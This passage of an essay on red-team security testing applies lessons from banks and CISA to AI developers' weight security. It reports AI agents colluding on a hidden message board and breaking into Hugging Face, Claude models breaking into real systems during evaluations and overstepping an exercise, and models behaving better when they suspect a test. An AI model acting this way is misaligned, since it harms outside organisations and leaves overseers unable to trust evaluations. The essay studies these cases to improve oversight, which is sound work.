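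The defenders were also used to catching the particular methods of their own internal red team. CISA's team used different methods and avoided nearly all of the defenders' detection rules. Airport screeners who recognised the testers' usual bag had the same problem.

The failure is more worrying because CISA gave the defenders extra chances. After reaching its main goals, the team switched to a wider range of methods, often less sophisticated ones, to attract attention, and it didn't delete the records of its activity.

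Even this test was not completely secret. The team promptly told a few trusted contacts about the flaw in the web server, because leaving it unpatched would have exposed the organisation to real attackers. The organisation still took more than two weeks to install the update, and CISA found that an unknown outsider had exploited the same flaw.

SILENTSHIELD shows that a skilled team could stay inside one large organisation for months, but not how many others are equally exposed. Testing only organisations that request it would be a poor way to find out, because they may take security more seriously than others. The infrastructure organisation in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, for example, had requested its test.

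### Listing the limits beside the result

All these tests still restrict the attackers. Under the ECB's handbook, they may not blackmail, threaten or bribe employees, although real criminals can. They may not deliberately interrupt a bank's critical services. In Britain they may stop at the point from which they could launch a destructive attack, and tests normally exclude physical attacks and attempts to overwhelm a system with traffic. The attackers also have less time and money than a hostile state, and probably weaker tools.

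Since nobody can remove these limits, the sensible alternative is to report them with the result. The European Commission requires this in the summary report that a firm sends to its authority. The authority also issues an attestation, a certificate confirming that the test took place, which other countries' authorities can accept instead of ordering their own test. The attestation has to contain much less:

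| Information about the test | Required in the summary report | Required in the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Functions covered | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for leaving functions out | Yes | No |
| Use of the firm's own staff as attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Help given to the attackers | Yes | No |
| Open cooperation with the defenders | Yes | No |
| Targets reached and missed | Yes | No |

A firm whose attackers reached every target could therefore receive much the same attestation as one whose attackers reached none. The attestation certifies only that the firm held a proper test, so it is not evidence that the firm is secure. Foreign authorities that join a test as observers also receive the summary report, so they can better judge how secure the firm is.

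Other kinds of exercise could easily adopt the fuller list. The report on the imaginary missile battery would then include the ban on jamming beside the result, but not how much jamming would have changed that result. Asking the attackers what more they could have achieved, as CBEST does, helps fill that gap, although their answer is an estimate.

### Cost, risk and the firm's influence

The ECB cites cost as a reason for testing only about once every three years. A twelve-week test covers roughly 8% of that period, so a weakness that appears just after one test may remain for years before the next. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommended combining them with automated checks and firms' own testing. This would help find missing updates, which software can check for daily, but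 would do less to reveal whether a helpdesk worker would give a stranger a new password. The Pentagon's persistent red teams address the same problem by working all year, but they need even more skilled people.

Attacking live systems can also crash them or destroy data, and a failure at a large bank could affect other firms. The Commission requires the control team to assess these risks before and throughout the test.

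Qualified attackers may be hard to find. The Commission normally requires a team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two other members with at least two years each. In exceptional circumstances, it lets firms hire people who fall short if the firms take extra precautions and record them. The Bank of England also wants firms to change attackers between tests and will question those that don't, though changing is harder when fewer companies qualify. SILENTSHIELD supports the Bank's advice, since the defenders there had learned to catch one team's methods.

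The regulators' dependence on the tested firm is harder to fix. Attackers who want to work for the firm again have a reason to go easy on it, as critics said of the guard company that supplied mock attackers for American nuclear plants. The EU limits the use of a firm's own staff as attackers and bars the most significant banks from using them, but an outside company still depends on the firm for its fee. Officials receive regular progress reports during the attack, which makes an obviously feeble effort harder to hide. They would be less likely to notice that the firm had left a weak system off its list, and the attackers, who are supposed to report such an omission, would have to accuse their own client.

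CISA avoided this conflict by using its own staff and a legal power to test without permission. Financial regulators could do the same, but they would have to employ enough skilled attackers and accept responsibility if one of them brought down a bank's payment system.

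## Testing the security of AI developers

An AI developer's most valuable possession may be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. No test that a developer could commission today would show that the most capable states could not steal the weights, mainly because the testers would not have those states' tools. Tests can support narrower claims, for example that a criminal gang would probably fail.

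### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of weight security use a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Levels 4 and 5 concern state-backed attackers.

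The 2026 draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art". A security company hired to test level 5 can't be years ahead of its own field, so it would be simulating a weaker attacker than the definition describes. An intelligence agency could simulate that attacker better. But the NSA's lawyers kept its secret equipment out of Eligible Receiver 97, and the agency would probably be even less willing to use it on a private company's computers, where employees might figure out how it worked.

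Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the report's team identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each. If a developer has a 99% chance of stopping each kind, and the chances are independent, a red team that tries ten will fail completely 90% of the time, but a state that tries all 38 will get in 32% of the time.

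The RAND team also recommended a preliminary set of security measures for each level, so a developer can claim a level by showing that it has installed the measures. That is much easier to check than whether the measures would stop a spy agency. Such claims call for caution, because meeting most of the relevant standards gave Pentagon commands little protection against red teams.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

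*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed that neither was fully at that level.

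Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, since an outsider can miss working controls as easily as unfixed weaknesses. But Anthropic had already conceded the larger point in its August risk report. As Faisal relates, it put two kinds of attacker "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer could yet meet that standard.

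As of 2026, the stated scope of Anthropic's safeguards does not include top state attackers, so passing a test that kept to that scope would be little evidence that the safeguards could stop one. Mock attacks on nuclear plants are similarly little evidence of how well the plants could defend against drones.

Developers also have a reason to prefer easier tests. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company that failed a realistic test would have to choose between adopting them and keeping its speed.

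Rosen wanted the American government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. That would also make their tests more realistic, because red teams could imitate what foreign hackers do. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further, saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

### Reviewers who come by invitation

Some of what Anthropic publishes about weight security describes its defences. Its February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers includes an overview of weight security and a list of notable controls. Readers can learn from such a list which controls the company has installed, but not whether a red team got past them.

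Outsiders have more closely examined a related question, whether the models themselves might do serious harm. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the assessment covered the risk that the companies might lose control of AI agents working inside them. METR didn't try to steal anything, so its work can't show how well the companies would resist a foreign state, but it does show how much a developer lets an outsider see and publish.

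The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. By November the company could remove only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automating AI research.

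In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few people, that its staff are too close socially to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR had itself disclosed the social ties.

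The November review is some evidence against the claim that METR can't be independent, because the reviewers publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question that mattered to the company. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, though. By contrast, a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and CISA's red team didn't need an invitation to spend five months inside a government network.

### The European code

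The European Union has come closer to asking for actual break-in tests. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security that, according to the European Commission, applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the chapter expects these companies to arrange regular independent security reviews, use frequent red-teaming to check network and physical access, and reward outsiders who find flaws in their software. It also expects them to test the integrity of their staff, since an employee with the right access may be the easiest way in.

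CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. Companies must comply with the law behind it, but they can show their compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could begin enforcing that law on 2 August 2026.

Before releasing a model, a company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP. Regulators may learn about weaknesses that the public never hears about. Still, a company could satisfy a call for frequent red-teaming with a series of three-day tests. The EU's rules for large banks are stricter because they set a minimum length for the simulated attack.

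### Agents that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the break-in surprised OpenAI's officials. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

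The evaluation measured what the agents could do, apparently on the assumption that the barriers around them would hold. If OpenAI tested those barriers beforehand, the tests did not show that hundreds of agents might get through them together.

Anthropic discovered a similar weakness in tests of its own models. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' real systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

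Anthropic had audited the models for misalignment (a tendency to act against their developers' intentions) before releasing them, but the audits gave no warning of behaviour this severe. The company has since added tests aimed directly at such behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that the model cannot succeed within the rules.

Anthropic's first search for past incidents was also incomplete. It scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three break-ins. The company didn't find the fourth, from January, until August, when it was collecting transcripts to give to METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

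These cases involved models getting out, which is a different problem from spies breaking in, and nobody stole weights. They are relevant because both companies relied on a supposedly sealed environment that had a way through it. A developer testing its defences against theft would rely on similar assumptions about which networks are connected.

### Stopping the test and scoring it

Suppose a red team is one step away from reaching the weights of a model still in training. The next step might corrupt months of work, so the company halts the attack. This would be as reasonable as refloating the fleet in Millennium Challenge 2002, provided the company reports that the attackers were one step away. If it reports only that nobody reached the weights, it presents a near-certain loss as a pass.

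A company could also narrow the test before it starts. *Security* mentions that some developers' weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although companies were likely to move them into data centres. Testers allowed to attack only the data centre would miss those copies. Both examples are inferences from older exercises, not accusations against a particular developer.

There is better evidence about companies deciding whether an attack counted. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that Claude's break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this position, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

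The first explanation was partly true, because Claude could not have reached those systems without the faulty connection. General Kernan had made a similar point in 2002 when he blamed the simulation for the loss of his fleet. In both cases the fault made the attack possible but didn't explain everything that followed. An outside referee would have had less reason to treat the convenient explanation as complete.

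A related difficulty is that Anthropic's large search used one of the company's models to judge the conduct of others. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had picked out. Nobody could read that many by hand, and the search did find all four known incidents again, but finding them shows only that Claude recognises incidents like those four. An outside group could hide invented incidents of other kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

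In a test of weight security, the hardest ruling would be on whether the theft itself succeeded. Few companies would let a hired team take real weights, so someone has to decide whether the defenders would have noticed the copying in time. That decision can determine the result, as the assumed hit rate did for the missile battery, so the company's own security staff should not make it.

### Time, tools and notice

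A company's test is likely to understate how much a patient attacker gains from extra time. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that a skilled team would need six months on average to reach the weights, and that its times vary in the way the Swedish researchers found with their students. The team would then fail to reach the weights in 93% of two-week tests and 58% of 14-week tests. A state that kept trying for two years would succeed 98% of the time. No public figures show how long developers' red teams usually get.

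Relying on ordinary tools may limit red teams less than it used to. An Anthropic study of how people misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 concluded, according to CyberScoop, that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If that is right, a red team with a good AI model imitates a state more closely than the Pentagon's teams did in 2019. A developer at level 3 would also have to stop better criminals than it did in 2024. But states can still do things that software does not provide, such as placing an employee inside a company or pressing a supplier to cooperate.

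Advance notice would distort some results much more than others. A company that knows the date can easily remind everyone to be suspicious of strange e-mails that week, but it can't rebuild its network just for the test, and if it did, the improvement would probably last. The European code's tests of staff integrity would be nearly worthless if the staff knew about them. The evidence on advance notice again comes from airports and nuclear sites, because developers' experience of leaked tests is not public. To keep a test secret, a developer could tell only a small control group, as British banks do.

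Some AI models remark during a test that they are probably being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replayed an incident from its own work, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test. Their better behaviour may therefore be partly a reaction to the test, as it was with the guards at Y-12 who knew the plan. Unlike those guards, the models are not tipped off, so keeping the date secret would not help, and testers have to make the test look more like ordinary work. A model may also say that it is being tested and still act as it would have otherwise. It can also be wrong about being in a test, as in Anthropic's four incidents, where Claude was in the position of a mock attacker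 who has been told that his rifle is loaded with blanks when it is not.

### Clouds and withheld findings

Leading developers train and run many of their models in cloud companies' data centres. These companies might refuse to let a developer test their systems, as they refused the Pentagon's red teams. The developer's testers could then attack its own accounts and software, but not the underlying machines or the cloud company's staff. This is an inference, and large developers might be able to negotiate more access than the Pentagon did. Critics put Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, and a customer of that size can bargain over what it may test.

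The limit would matter more because Anthropic has placed "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. If that term includes engineers at a cloud company, neither the safeguards nor the tests would cover a thief with a pass to the data centre.

There is direct evidence of withheld findings. Anthropic (2025) explained that the public version of its pilot risk report leaves out text that could help people misuse its models or that was commercially sensitive. METR saw all of the removed text, and Anthropic asked it whether the cuts were appropriate. This arrangement is sensible as long as the public version leaves readers with roughly the right impression.

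In their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, after seeing examples the company had left out of the public version of its August risk report. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

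So anyone who read everything public would have been too confident in the monitoring, even though METR's review itself appeared uncensored. Tests of weight security could mislead the public in the same way, and the reasons for secrecy are stronger there because a list of working attacks would help thieves. A company could still publish how long the attackers had, what was off limits and how far they got. European banks must give their regulators similar information.

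Developers sometimes publish embarrassing failings. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the failings Anthropic disclosed in August included a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only to look secure could have left this out, so Anthropic's reports deserve more trust than its interests alone would suggest. But Anthropic chose which failings to describe, and outsiders can't tell how many it left out.

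### What limited tests are good for

A heavily constrained test can still find flaws worth fixing. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT. Such programmes limit what participants may do, but OpenAI was better off learning of the weakness from them than from a thief. Preparing for a review can also help, as Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

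Tests with fewer constraints can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, testers gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with the model's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. They deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was their normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

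Human red teams are easier to control, but they face the same legal problem. A developer can give them permission to attack its own systems, but not those of a supplier, a cloud company or an employee at home, where a real spy might start. A test of weight security would therefore have some limits even if the developer wanted none.

The older exercises show how rules can distort a result, but they are a biased guide to how often this happens. People still discuss Millennium Challenge, the leak at Y-12 and the airport tests of 2015 because the stories are dramatic. Journalists seldom cover a test that finds three flaws and leads to three repairs. The Pentagon's annual reports on its cyber red teams are better evidence of how common the problem is, because they cover good years as well as bad ones.

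Some of the pressures in those exercises would be weaker at an AI company. General Kernan restarted the exercise partly because his paratroopers and their aircraft could not wait. A developer whose red team breaks in on the first morning can record the result, repair the flaw and invite the team back the following month.
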